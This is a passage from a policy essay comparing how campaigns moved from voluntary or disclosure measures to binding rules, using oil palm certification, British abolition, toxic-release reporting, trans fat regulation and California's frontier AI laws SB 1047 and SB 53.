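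About 97% of the forest loss on certified plantations had happened before the companies applied. When the analysis matched plantations only up to 2003, before the RSPO existed, deforestation was 36% higher than expected four to eight years before certification. Some companies may have hurried to clear land while they still could. A more innocent explanation is that a plantation needs a working mill before it can get a certificate, and a company has to clear and plant a lot of land to supply a mill. Certified plantations had lost 84% of their forest since 2000, compared with 38% for uncertified ones.

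Indonesian law made this worse by requiring companies to use all the farmable land they leased, forest included. An RSPO member could comply with both the law and the standard by not leasing forested land, or by giving the forested part back. Its record would then look clean, but someone else might clear the forest.

Heilmayr, Carlson and Benedict (2020), in *Deforestation spillovers from oil palm sustainability certification*, looked for damage of this kind in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo. They followed about 48,000 forested points from 2004 to 2016 and compared those near many certified mills with those near few. Certified mills seem to have shifted clearing from the state forest zone, where growing oil palm is mostly illegal, to land zoned for farming. Their presence prevented about 49 square kilometres of clearing in the forest zone and added about 46 on the land zoned for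 farming. The mills may have asked outside growers to prove that their fruit was legal, which would have given small farmers a reason to clear land where they could get a title.

The researchers found no sign that RSPO members had shifted clearing to their own uncertified plantations. With the direct effects included, their central estimate was that certification had saved 52 square kilometres of forest in Kalimantan, though in about a fifth of their simulations it saved none. Even the highest estimate of the forest saved was under 2% of the 14,432 square kilometres cleared on the region's oil palm concessions after the first certificate in 2009.

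### What the no-deforestation policies did

Researchers have had less time to study NDPE policies, and for years they lacked data on who sold to whom. Stigler and colleagues obtained this data for 2018 to 2020 and compared plantations linked to a company with a no-deforestation pledge to those linked to a company without one, before and after the pledges took effect.

| Company linked to the plantation | Plantations | Forest cleared per year, 2001–2012 | Forest cleared per year, 2018–2020 |
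|---|---|---|---|
| Mill owner with a pledge | 328 | 7.10% | 0.48% |
| Mill owner without a pledge | 164 | 7.12% | 0.62% |
| Refiner with a pledge | 204 | 8.42% | 0.42% |
| Refiner without a pledge | 27 | 9.56% | 1.06% |

Clearing almost stopped on the pledged plantations, as the companies had promised. Only about 3% of them lost more than 1% of their forest a year in the later period, so this was not mere decoupling. But clearing almost stopped on the other plantations too. Among plantations linked to mill owners, the rate fell by 6.6 percentage points with a pledge and 6.5 points without one. The comparison between refiners is much weaker, because it includes only 27 plantations without a pledge and the two groups' trends already differed before any company made a pledge.

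Stigler and colleagues' data don't quite establish their conclusion that the pledges added nothing to a decline already under way. The margin of error on the mill-owner comparison ranges from a reduction of about 1.4 points a year to an increase of about 1.2. By 2018 the pledged plantations were losing only half a point a year, so the study might have missed the pledges' effect even if they had prevented more clearing than took place.

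The pledges may also have influenced growers not covered by them. A grower who sells to a refiner without a pledge this year may need to sell to one with a pledge next year, and so has a reason not to clear forest in the meantime. If many growers reasoned this way, comparing covered and uncovered growers would understate the policies' effect. The researchers reran the analysis with growers less likely to have been influenced, but those results either showed no effect or came from groups too different to compare.

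Clearing would probably have slowed even without pledges. By 2012 forest covered only about a tenth of the average plantation's land, whether or not the plantation was under a pledge. The government also stopped issuing permits for primary forest and peatland in 2011, banned the clearing of deep peat in 2016 and suspended permits for new oil palm plantations from 2018 to 2021. Critics, however, found all of these measures full of loopholes.

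Palm oil also became less profitable as its price fell by half, from $1,077 a tonne in 2011 to $523 in 2019. Gaveau and colleagues found that a 1% fall in price was associated with a 1.08% fall in new industrial plantations and a 0.68% fall in forest loss. At that rate, the drop in price would have cut new industrial planting by a little over half. New planting of all kinds fell by 80%, from 800,000 hectares a year in 2012 to 160,000 in 2019. The fall in price therefore doesn't explain the whole decline, and company policies may have contributed. But planting by small farmers, whom traders find much harder to monitor, fell in much the same way as planting by companies. This suggests that much of the decline was due to price or something else that affected everyone. The satellite images probably missed some of the small farms' latest planting, which weakens the comparison.

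The best test of a no-deforestation policy is a year when clearing forest would be profitable. Palm oil's price roughly doubled between 2019 and 2021, to $1,039 a tonne, but forest loss on the concessions that Stigler and colleagues followed stayed below 1% a year through 2022. This is mildly encouraging, but companies that have stopped expanding need time to start again, and most of these concessions had little forest left to clear.

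### Did certification prepare the way or get in it?

Certification made NDPE policies easier to carry out. Indonesia has no complete public map of who controls which plantation, but the RSPO publishes audit reports that include plantation boundaries. Stigler and colleagues used RSPO documents to map plantations and work out which mills they supplied. Traders could do the same to check their suppliers, and campaigners could do it to check the traders. Growers had also been surveying their land for areas of high conservation value for years before Wilmar told its suppliers to protect those areas. The executives who received Greenpeace's demands had already accepted, at least in public, that palm oil buyers were partly responsible for what growers did.

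Nestlé and Wilmar had joined the RSPO before they made their stricter promises. This is only weak evidence for momentum, because many of the industry's large companies were members and selection could also explain the pattern.

The argument for lock-in rests mainly on timing. New planting peaked in 2009 and again in 2012, when the RSPO was the industry's main answer to its critics. At the time, a food company could answer questions about rainforests by giving the date when it would buy only certified oil. This was in effect pre-emption, whether or not anyone intended it. Some campaigners called it greenwashing. The RSPO also gave growers a say in how fast the standard tightened. In 2013 its members again decided against a ban on deforestation, and Wilmar announced one later that year.

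But RSPO certification did not protect Nestlé in 2010, and nobody knows whether big buyers would have accepted a ban on deforestation in 2005 if the RSPO hadn't existed. They would have had very few maps and no agreed definition of which logged forests were worth keeping. Certification seems to have helped companies keep their no-deforestation commitments but done little to persuade them to commit. They committed because Greenpeace and other groups stopped arguing about certificates and named a supplier, then a trader.

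The harder promise had also become cheaper to keep by the time companies kept it. In 2008, a no-deforestation policy would have stopped growers from clearing valuable land during a boom. Ten years later, most of the forest on their concessions was gone and the price of palm oil was low. The apparent step from a cheap commitment to a costly constraint therefore happened partly because the constraint had become less costly, and much of that drop in cost came from the clearing that campaigners had wanted to prevent.

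The stricter policies then helped raise the older standard. Carlson told Mongabay (2017) that the RSPO's rules were not enough for companies that had promised zero deforestation, though she did not think buyers should abandon the scheme. The National Wildlife Federation, an American conservation group that took part in her study, said the RSPO would have to protect regrowing forest and all peatland to match those promises. In late 2018 the RSPO changed its standard to protect high carbon stock forests. It also began requiring certified mills to buy only legal fruit from outside growers, which it had previously just encouraged. Members thus tightened a weak standard once their customers had demanded more elsewhere, the reverse of what people who fear lock-in expect.

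In Brazilian soy, campaigners won a strict rule first, but the big traders later abandoned it. In 2006, under pressure from environmental groups and foreign buyers, the main traders agreed to a moratorium on soy from newly cleared land in the Amazon, with a cut-off date that now stands at July 2008. It reduced deforestation in at-risk areas by 35% in its first decade, according to research described in *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium* (Sá Pessoa, 2026). Farmers resented it because Brazilian law lets them clear a fifth of their land in the Amazon. In 2025 the competition authority began investigating the traders as a possible cartel. The traders also stood to lose tax benefits (Chandrasekhar, 2026, *Sustainable soy*), because soy-growing states had passed laws withdrawing tax breaks from companies that took part. The big traders left the moratorium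 in January 2026. In August the Supreme Court upheld the state laws but also ruled that the moratorium was constitutional. According to the same research, the end of the moratorium could lead to the clearing of up to 1.4 million more hectares in the next decade.

### What is voluntary and what is law

RSPO certification and NDPE policies are both still voluntary. The RSPO had 6,106 active members in 105 countries by early 2025, according to *Sustainable palm oil certification inadvertently affects production efficiency in Malaysia*. The Indonesian government's restrictions on new permits apply whatever a company has promised, but they mostly concern land not yet allocated.

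The European Union has gone further with its Deforestation Regulation. Companies that sell palm oil, soy, cocoa, coffee, cattle, rubber or wood in the EU, or export them from it, will have to prove that the goods do not come from land deforested after 2020 and that the producers obeyed local law. The maximum fine must be at least 4% of a company's turnover in the EU, according to the accountancy firm EY (2026). Companies can use an RSPO certificate as supporting evidence, but it does not exempt them from these requirements.

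The EU has postponed the law twice. It is now due to apply to large companies from 30 December 2026 and to most of the smallest from 30 June 2027, according to the European Commission's *Delay until December 2026 and other developments*. The law firm Hogan Lovells reads the Commission's latest review as a signal that there will be no third delay. In October there was still speculation about one (Bambridge-Sutton, 2026, *The EUDR is on the horizon*), and the United States strongly opposed the law. Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) reported that the December date still stood at the end of that month and that large palm oil companies risked breaking the rules.

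Bambridge-Sutton says most of the food industry now supports the law, including the chocolate makers Ferrero and Barry Callebaut. Companies that already pay to trace their supplies would benefit if their competitors had to pay as well. California's clean-energy firms defended the state's climate law for a similar reason. If voluntary policies led these companies to invest in tracing, those policies helped create support for a binding rule, even if they saved little forest themselves.

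Stigler and colleagues expect the vast majority of palm oil from Indonesia's large concessions to meet the European rule, because companies cleared the land well before the 2020 cut-off. Small farmers may have more trouble. Refiners change the mills they buy from so often that they may find it simplest to supply Europe from a few large plantations they can trace, and stop buying from small farmers altogether.

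## Ending the British slave trade before slavery itself

Palm oil campaigners pressed companies first, and governments wrote binding rules later. British opponents of slavery took their main demands to Parliament, but they also started with only part of what they wanted. Parliament banned the British trade in captives from Africa in 1807. It did not vote to end slavery in the colonies until 1833, and then made most of the people it freed work unpaid for their former owners until 1838.

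### Why the committee left slavery alone

Twelve men formed a committee against the slave trade in London on 22 May 1787. When ten of them met on 7 June to choose a permanent title, they had to decide whether to oppose slavery as well. Clarkson, a founder who gathered much of the committee's evidence, gives the reasons for their decision in *The History of the Rise, Progress and Accomplishment of the Abolition*.

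The members soon agreed that attacking both the slave trade and slavery would be "to aim at too much" and might lose them everything. They also thought that ending either one would eventually end the other. If planters could buy no more Africans, they would have to keep the people they already enslaved alive by working them less hard, encouraging marriage and taking better care of pregnant women and children. Once planters saw that this was profitable, they might grant further rights, until the people on their estates were nearly free. Starting with better treatment would work too, because more children would survive and the planters would no longer need the trade.

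The committee targeted the slave trade before slavery itself for practical reasons. Parliament clearly had the right to regulate commerce, but it may not have had the right to interfere within colonies that had their own legislatures. Warships and customs officers could enforce a ban on the trade, but nobody in London could make planters on the islands obey a law on slavery. A ban on the trade also left planters with the people they already claimed to own, so opponents could not fairly accuse the committee of attacking property.

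Granville Sharp, who had spent years fighting in the courts for enslaved people in England, was the only one of the ten to object. He told the others that they were guilty before God for abandoning everyone already enslaved. He failed to persuade them, but he still accepted the chairmanship and worked for the narrower aim.

Clarkson thought that a committee against slavery could not have succeeded for years, if ever. But he made this judgment after the trade had ended, and nobody had tried attacking slavery first. The committee's first demand was also costly, since a ban would put the slave merchants out of business and deprive planters of the workers they bought to replace those who died. The committee had chosen the costly constraint that the government could most easily enforce.

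### Twenty years to win the first demand

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1788 | Parliament limits how many captives a British ship may carry for its size |
| 1792 | The Commons votes to end the trade gradually, by 1796, but the Lords delay |
| 1806 | Parliament bans British traders from supplying foreign colonies |
| 1807 | Parliament bans the whole British trade |
| 1811 | Slave trading becomes a serious crime |
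| 1816 | Britain requires its colonies to register enslaved people |
| 1823 | The Commons resolves to improve the treatment of enslaved people |
| 1833 | Parliament votes to end slavery and pay the owners £20 million |
| 1838 | Compulsory unpaid "apprenticeship" ends |

The cheapest of these steps, the limit on crowding, came first. It originally lasted only a year, but Parliament kept renewing it. Although the limit was modest, its opponents fought it and predicted disaster, much as they later did over emancipation. Stronger measures did not follow quickly, and in 1791 the Commons rejected a motion to end the trade.

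A year later, after a wave of petitions and a sugar boycott, Henry Dundas persuaded the Commons to end the trade "gradually" instead of at once. Dundas was a minister and an ally of the West Indian planters. The Commons chose 1796 as the end date, but the Lords insisted on hearing evidence and then postponed the matter. By 1793 the Commons would not renew its resolution.

William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in the Commons, wanted the trade to end immediately and turned Dundas down. Dundas had also proposed to free newborn children, who would work for a few years to repay their owners for bringing them up. Thirty years later, in *An Appeal to the Religion, Justice, and Humanity of the Inhabitants*, Wilberforce regretted the refusal. He wrote that if the abolitionists had known how soon public feeling would fade, they might have accepted, and slavery would almost have disappeared by 1823.

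This was probably too hopeful. The Lords had blocked even a delayed end to the trade, so they would hardly have agreed to free children. Anyone born before the plan began would also have stayed enslaved, including many adults still alive in 1823. But Wilberforce had a point about timing, because the campaigners had refused a compromise when support was strongest and then waited fifteen years for the ban.

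The 1806 law, which stopped British merchants from supplying enslaved people to foreign colonies, looks more like a step in a series of escalating demands. Sharp had recommended a similar bill to an archbishop in 1793, arguing that it would make full abolition easier by reducing the number of people with a financial interest in opposing it. That bill failed in the Lords the following year. After the 1806 law passed, Parliament banned the rest of the trade in less than a year.

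Sharp's reasoning may have been right, but a new government had also taken office. Clarkson dedicated his history to nine of its twelve cabinet ministers, in thanks for their help. Support from the cabinet could explain both laws, in which case the first may have done little to bring about the second.

### Enforcing the ban

At first, traders who broke the 1807 law risked only their ships and money. According to the preface to the 1839 edition of Clarkson's history, one successful voyage in three or four repaid all the losses, so many traders could treat the penalties as a cost of business. The British trade died out after Parliament made slave trading a felony in 1811, which allowed courts to send traders to a penal colony.

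The ban did much less to reduce the trade under other flags. In 1839 foreign ships were still taking more than 100,000 people a year to Cuba and Brazil. British naval crews earned a bounty for every captive on a ship they seized, which gave them a reason to wait offshore until the traders had loaded their victims.

The colonial registers were meant to stop planters from smuggling in new captives. Owners had to list each enslaved person's name, age, sex and birthplace, and then report births, deaths and sales, usually every three years. Historians can also use these returns to check the committee's 1787 prediction.

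### Did planters treat people better?

The total population suggests that they did not. *Population and Labor in the British Caribbean in the Early Nineteenth Century* (Higman 1986) found that the number of enslaved people in the British Caribbean fell 14%, from 775,000 in 1807 to 665,000 in 1834. Barbados was an important exception. Wilberforce blamed overwork and hunger for the decline, and pointed out that the enslaved population of the United States was growing in a climate he considered less healthy for Africans.

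Part of the fall, however, was a delayed effect of the ban. Merchants had mostly shipped young adults, and once the trade stopped, those already in the colonies grew old without younger arrivals to replace them. In Demerara-Essequibo, now part of Guyana, the share of enslaved people over 50 rose from 4.3% in 1817 to 14.1% in 1832.

Suppose an estate has 40 people born in Africa, most of them past the age of having children, and 60 born locally. If two of the African-born people die in a year, while the locally born have two births and two deaths, the estate's population falls by 2%. Yet the locally born are replacing themselves, and their treatment may have improved.

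Ward (2022), in *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32*, separated the two groups in the Jamaican registers and found that people born on the island were replacing themselves by the late 1820s, and that more infants and young children were surviving. A child would not do profitable work for years, so owners seem to have been investing in their future workforce, much as the committee had predicted.

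Twenty years is a long time to wait for that result, and "replacing themselves" is a low standard of welfare. Morgan, in *Slave Women and Reproduction in Jamaica, c.1776–1834*, argues that the population failed to grow largely because of poor food and the harsh routine of sugar work. Planters also responded to the labour shortage by moving a larger share of enslaved people into sugar. Higman estimates that 57% worked in sugar in 1810 and 63% in 1830. The total enslaved population fell by about a tenth in those years, but the number growing sugar hardly changed. For a short time, dealers also moved people from poorer colonies such as the Bahamas to newer sugar regions.

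The committee's other hope, that better treatment would grow into rights, came to very little. Wilberforce wrote in 1823 that creditors could still seize a man and sell him apart from his family, courts would not hear an enslaved person's evidence against a white man, and drivers still whipped people at their work. Several colonies had passed laws to improve conditions, but George Prevost, the governor of one of them, admitted that its legislature had seen its law from the start as a way "to avert the interference of the mother country". The law was both pre-emption, because it helped to keep Parliament away, and decoupling, because the planters ignored it.

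American history also counts against the committee's theory. The United States banned the import of captives from 1808, and by 1860 it had nearly four million enslaved people. Because more of them survived, owners no longer depended on the trade, but they became no more willing to give up slavery.

### Sixteen years without a national campaign

The campaign against slavery itself began only in 1823, with a new society "for the Mitigation and Gradual Abolition of Slavery". Some of the delay came from the prediction that ending the trade would lead to the end of slavery. Heyrick's 1824 pamphlet, *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition*, argued that abolitionists had assumed this too readily. Families who had given up West Indian sugar went back to buying it. A real victory had persuaded the public that the rest would follow, which is close to what people who fear lock-in expect.

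The campaigners also founded the African Institution in 1807 to monitor the new ban on the slave trade, press other countries to copy it and promote development in Africa. Britain was at war with France for most of the next eight years. Getting registers of enslaved people adopted took further effort, but the ban would have been harder to enforce without them.

The old promise not to touch slavery may have held the abolitionists back too. The committee had kept its aim narrow partly so that it could deny any plan to free the enslaved. Repeating that denial for twenty years probably helped to win votes in Parliament, but it made it awkward to demand emancipation next. Wilberforce instead attributed the delay to public ignorance of what slavery was like, and admitted that his appeal was overdue.

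This doesn't prove that a campaign against slavery would have started sooner if the committee had followed Sharp. Such a campaign might have failed in the 1790s and left both the trade and slavery in place. But the sixteen-year delay was a real drawback of expecting the end of the trade to bring about the end of slavery.

### The cheap resolutions of 1823

The new campaign started with another modest demand. In May 1823, Thomas Fowell Buxton, who had taken over from Wilberforce in the Commons, proposed a motion against slavery. The government responded with its own resolutions for "effectual and decisive measures" to improve the treatment of enslaved people. The Commons adopted them with no votes against, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

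The resolutions were easy to agree to because they required so little. Hansard also records a petition from the West Indian colonies' agents, who opposed any interference with the laws on slavery but did not object to better treatment of enslaved people. The government left most colonies to write their own reforms. By the next year, as Heyrick complained, it was imposing its programme only on Trinidad, and elsewhere a driver could still strip a woman and flog her in front of her family.

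The resolutions were of some use to the campaigners. They anticipated a time when enslaved people would share the rights of the king's other subjects, and a later speaker recorded in Hansard read this as a pledge of complete abolition. Campaigners could therefore accuse the government of breaking its word, but they still had to win abolition itself.

### Elizabeth Heyrick's case for asking for everything

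Elizabeth Heyrick, a campaigner from Leicester, thought the abolitionists had caused this disappointment themselves. The committee of 1787 had feared that demanding too much would lose them everything, but Heyrick replied that its successors were now in danger of "losing all by having asked too little".

She argued that people act while they are shocked, and that delay lets them get used to an evil they have only just recognised. A demand for gradual freedom therefore uses up the public anger that could have won immediate freedom. She already saw signs of this in people who were tired of the subject and said it should be left to Parliament. Moderation had not earned the planters' goodwill either, since they denounced the gradual plan as furiously as they would have an immediate one.

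Heyrick also answered the claim that freed people would riot or refuse to work. She cited Clarkson's research on some 500,000 people freed in various places, many of them suddenly, in the French colony of Saint-Domingue (now Haiti). Clarkson had found no case in which they abused their freedom, and the massacres in Saint-Domingue had happened while slavery still existed. When planters demanded £64 million in compensation, she replied that the people who had worked for nothing should be paid first.

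Her own plan was for the public to stop buying West Indian sugar, which did not depend on Parliament. She claimed that slavery would end if a tenth of the population took part. She didn't explain this figure, and it seems too low. Planters already relied on import duties to keep out cheaper sugar from India, so losing a tenth of their customers would have hurt them, but many would probably have cut their prices or planted less before freeing anyone.

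Her argument about the planters' anger is better, although she overlooks part of the case for moderation. The abolitionists needed the votes of MPs who owned no plantations, and who may well have found a gradual demand easier to accept. The unanimous vote of 1823 is evidence for both sides, because moderation won everyone's support but achieved almost nothing.

The American publisher who reissued Heyrick's pamphlet in 1838 wrote that it had converted the British leaders, but if it did, it took some time. Women's anti-slavery societies adopted her demand first. In 1830 the Birmingham women's society threatened to withhold its donation unless the national society dropped the word "gradual" from its title, and the national society did so that year. According to Ward, the leaders lost patience with gradual reform in 1830 and 1831, after seven years in which the colonies had done little. More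 of them may have changed their minds because the moderate demand had failed than because of Heyrick's arguments.

### The revolt in Jamaica, and a new Parliament

When news of the campaigners' harder line reached Jamaica, many enslaved people came to believe that freedom was theirs to take. A revolt began on 27 December 1831. The rebels damaged around a tenth of the island's sugar estates, and troops and militia reportedly killed about 500 people while putting the revolt down. Ward regards the revolt as the immediate cause of Parliament's 1833 vote to abolish slavery, because MPs wanted to prevent another uprising.

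Ward found little sign in the registers that people rebelled because their treatment had got worse. The rate of escapes stayed steady through the 1820s and was usually below average on the estates that later rebelled. Baptist missionaries had let enslaved men lead congregations with little supervision, which gave the rebels a network for organising.

The revolt and the campaign are therefore hard to treat as rival explanations. The demand for immediate freedom helped to start the revolt, which then made it dangerous for Parliament to delay. Hansard's *Negro Slavery* records that in April 1831, before the revolt, Buxton introduced a motion for abolition by assuring planters that he felt no hostility towards them. In May 1832 he asked the Commons for a committee to consider how to end slavery.

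Parliament changed between the revolt and the final vote. The Reform Act of 1832 abolished many small constituencies that rich patrons had controlled, some of them friends of the planters, and gave seats to large towns where the campaign was popular. At the election that December, many candidates promised to vote against slavery. The revolt, the reform and the harder demand all came within about three years, so no one can say precisely how much each contributed to the result. The ban of 1807 did not directly cause any of the three, though many campaigners had worked on both the ban and the harder demand.

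### Was slavery already failing as a business?

In 1944 the historian Eric Williams argued that profits from the slave trade had helped to pay for Britain's industrial revolution, and that Britain turned against slavery once its Caribbean colonies were in decline. If he was right about the decline, campaigners won mainly because meeting their demands no longer cost Britain much.

Other historians have disputed both claims. Briefings for Britain's *Britain, Slavery, and Anti-Slavery* (2021), a partisan pamphlet that defends the country's record, quotes David Brion Davis's view that scholars had "wholly discredited" the claim about industrial profits. Seymour Drescher disputed the claim of decline in 1977, using trade figures to argue that the slave colonies were still growing and valuable when Parliament banned the trade. On his account, Britain gave up a profitable business, so the campaigners'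 pressure mattered more.

Drescher's case is strong for 1807. In 1802 the MP George Canning warned that Trinidad, which Britain had recently captured, had almost as much unused land fit for sugar as Jamaica. Planters there wanted captives to clear it. Williams's argument fits 1833 better, because by then sugar prices had fallen and many estates were in debt. Owners who were losing money had more reason to accept compensation.

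The trade ban may have helped most by stopping slavery from spreading to this new land. Trinidad had only about 21,000 enslaved people in 1834. With as many per square mile as Jamaica, it would have had about 130,000, on Higman's figures. More owners would then have defended slavery, and buying them out would have cost more. The ban therefore kept slavery smaller than it would have been. Country Studies' *The Sugar Revolutions and Slavery* overstates the effect when it calls the end of the trade a blow from which Caribbean slavery could not recover, given how long slavery lasted afterwards.

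### The price of the second demand

The Act of 1833 gave the owners £20 million, a little under a third of what they had demanded when Heyrick was writing, and gave enslaved people nothing. Officials divided the money according to the average prices of people sold between 1823 and 1830.

Most of them also had to wait for their freedom. From August 1834, those over six became "apprentices", who owed 45 hours of unpaid work a week, according to Statista's *Jamaica's slave population in select years between 1734 and 1833*. Their status changed so little that the 1835 census in what is now Belize still listed them as slaves, according to the Statistical Institute of Belize. Campaigners went back to Parliament with new evidence of abuse, and apprenticeship ended in 1838, two years early for field workers.

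### How far Parliament resembles a company

Parliament had powers that no company has. It could bind every British merchant and planter at once, so none lost business to a British competitor by obeying. It could enforce the law with a navy and criminal courts, and use taxpayers' money to compensate those who lost money. A company that accepts a costly demand pays for it out of its own profits, and may later reverse its decision without anyone's approval.

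MPs were also deciding mostly about other people's businesses. Some owned plantations, but most could vote for abolition without losing much themselves, which is rarely true of company directors. The planters and colonial legislatures more closely resemble a company under pressure. They praised better treatment, passed laws they didn't enforce, and asked to be left to reform at their own pace.

The comparison is most useful for understanding the campaigners, who, like any group campaigning against a company, had to choose a first demand, keep supporters interested after winning it, and decide when to ask for more. Their 1787 decision to target the trade first worked best where it relied on ships and customs officers to stop something from growing, and worst where it relied on planters to take the next step voluntarily.

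## Disclosure first: toxic releases, trans fat and AI transparency laws

The colonial registers that Britain introduced in 1816 let planters keep people enslaved but made them tell the government whom they held. Campaigners still often begin by asking for information. A company can publish a figure without giving up the business behind it, and its executives look bad if they refuse. American state laws on frontier AI developers have so far mostly required disclosure. Two older American disclosure rules turned out differently from each other. One made factories report the toxic chemicals they released, and it is still unclear how much it achieved. The other required food labels to list trans fat, and twelve years later a federal ban on its main source took effect.

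### From a published figure to a limit

Suppose a paint factory has to publish how much solvent it releases into the air each year. A local newspaper prints the figure, and the managers would rather cut the releases than explain them again next year. Shareholders may sell because they expect lawsuits or a stricter law. The figure may also surprise the managers if nobody at the factory had added up the losses before, and capturing solvent the company has paid for could save money. Officials can also compare factories, and one that releases ten times as much solvent as another making the same paint can't easily claim that a limit is impossible to meet.

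Any of these steps can fail. The newspaper may lose interest after the first year, or the factory may change how it estimates the figure. The figure may shock everyone, but nobody may have the power to order a cut. The company can also tell its critics that it hides nothing. A disclosure law might weaken the demand for tougher rules, as a voluntary programme did in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues.

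### The Toxics Release Inventory

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Manufacturing plants above a reporting threshold had to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) how much of each listed chemical they released, and the EPA put the figures in a public database. The inventory set no limit on releases. Nobody had kept such a record before, so the first figures, published in June 1989, were news even to people who knew that factories polluted.

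*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that newspapers were more likely to write about a company's releases if its figures were high. Companies in the inventory also lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day the figures came out. For a company worth $2 billion, that would be about 0.2%, much less than the falls researchers have measured after corporate scandals. But the loss is good evidence that shareholders learned something from the figures, because they would hardly have reacted to figures they already expected.

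Later research suggests that the figures reached some people more than others. *Press and Leaks* (Campa, 2012), a study of 25,523 plants, found that a plant's emissions got more press coverage where there were more newspapers nearby, so the same release might embarrass a company in one town and pass unnoticed in another. Sanders found that households changed their view of local pollution when the inventory gave them more data, although earlier studies had found no effect on what households did. Investors' reactions varied by industry, according to *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013).

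Reported releases fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1999, and the EPA gave much of the credit to publication and to the citizens' groups and journalists who used the data. The fall is hard to interpret. Companies work out their own figures, often by estimating rather than measuring, so reported releases can fall just because the estimating method changed. The totals are also based on weight, not toxicity, so a plant that replaces 100 tonnes of a mild solvent with 10 tonnes of a potent poison shows a 90% improvement. And if a plant releases 10 tonnes of a chemical one year and 9 tonnes the next, but drops below the reporting threshold, the database shows a fall of 10 tonnes instead of one.

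Even a real fall in releases might have had causes other than disclosure. Bui used data on oil refineries in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* to examine whether disclosure had caused the cuts, as most people believed. This is difficult because there are no earlier records to show whether releases were already falling. Many firms had also joined 33/50, the EPA's voluntary programme, and in 1990 Congress told the EPA to set binding limits for 189 hazardous air pollutants.

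Those limits are the closest this case comes to disclosure leading to constraint. The first figures had come out only a year earlier, and they gave politicians who wanted limits a national total to quote. But Congress had already told the EPA to regulate such pollutants in 1970, and the agency had dealt with only a handful in twenty years, so campaigners had a reason to demand a tougher law even without the inventory. The inventory's own rules still set no limit, so a plant that reports its releases correctly complies however large they are.

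### Trans fat, from label to ban

Food makers treat vegetable oil with hydrogen to make it firmer and slower to spoil. The resulting partially hydrogenated oil contains trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease. In *Artificial Trans Fat*, the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), an American consumer group, describes a 25-year campaign against trans fat. The campaign began with a request that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put trans fat on nutrition labels.

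| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1993 | CSPI first urges the FDA to require labels |
| 2003 | The FDA completes its labelling rule |
| 2004 | CSPI petitions the FDA to prohibit partially hydrogenated oils |
| 2006 | Labels become compulsory, and New York City votes to ban artificial trans fat in restaurants |
| 2008 | California passes a statewide restaurant ban |
| 2013 | The FDA provisionally finds that the oils are no longer generally recognised as safe |
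| 2015 | The FDA makes that finding final |
| 2018 | Manufacturers must stop adding the oils to most foods |

CSPI asked for the ban two years before the labels became compulsory, so it was already asking for more when it won its first demand.

The label informed shoppers, and it also led many manufacturers to change their recipes, because no biscuit maker wanted to print a number beside "trans fat" when a competitor could print zero. The FDA estimated that Americans ate about 78% less artificial trans fat in 2012 than in 2003, though stronger warnings from doctors and bans in several cities also contributed. Foods with less than half a gram per serving could still claim to have none, so someone who ate five servings of biscuits at 0.4 grams each would eat 2 grams of trans fat from a packet that declared zero.

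Restaurant meals carried no such label. In 2005 New York City's health department asked restaurants to stop using artificial trans fat voluntarily. About half used it before the request, and about half still did a year later. The city then banned it, and by the end of 2008 fewer than 2% of restaurants were using it. Because the city, the industry and the ingredient were the same, the case allows an unusually direct comparison between a voluntary request and a ban.

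The federal government could act without a new law. A company may use an ingredient without FDA approval if qualified experts generally recognise it as safe. The food industry had claimed this status for most partially hydrogenated oils because people had eaten them since before 1958. In the Federal Register (2015), the government's official journal, the FDA explained that a long history of use no longer counts once experts stop agreeing that an ingredient is safe. This moved the burden of proof from the agency to any company that wanted to keep using the oils, which would have to apply for approval and show with reasonable certainty that its use did no harm.

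The FDA received more than 6,000 comments on its provisional finding, over 4,500 of them form letters, and most supported the finding at least in part. Companies had plenty of warning. Winters (2015), in *The FDA's Determination on Artificial Trans Fat*, notes that people had expected the final order since 2013, and that it gave the industry another three years to comply. The FDA later gave the last products until January 2021 to move through distribution, according to the FDA's *Trans Fat*.

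Trans fat passes the first three tests, because the food companies that had to print the label later had to give up the oils, they did so, and the rule covered their competitors too. It is harder to say whether the label led to the ban. The label probably made the ban cheaper for manufacturers, because by 2013 it had helped push many of them into finding substitutes. Those companies had little left to lose from a ban and, like the food companies that back the EU's deforestation law, something to gain. But the FDA's legal reason for the ban was the medical evidence, which would have been just as strong without the label.

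### California rejects a limit and passes a disclosure law

California's legislature started with costly constraints on AI developers. In 2024 it passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a powerful model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties. The bill would also have required developers to have an outside auditor check their compliance every year, to let the state's Attorney General read the full audit, and to keep the ability to shut their models down promptly.

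Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked a group of experts for advice, which they gave in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The legislature based a new bill, SB 53, on that advice, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. A staff analysis for the California Legislature (2025) called it "much narrower than its predecessor", and legislators narrowed it further before passing it. The July version required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly. By September legislators had dropped the audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the requirement to report some incidents that caused no harm. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that the changes followed lobbying by the technology industry.

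The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in danger. They may not mislead the public about these risks or punish safety staff who report serious dangers.

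The law also requires a developer to follow its own framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. The Toxics Release Inventory imposed no such duty. But the developer writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the duty covers.

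SB 53 sets no standard for what a framework must contain, so each AI developer can describe its approach in its own words, and anyone comparing two developers has to read both frameworks. A shopper can compare the trans fat in two packets in a few seconds because nutrition labels give it in grams per serving.

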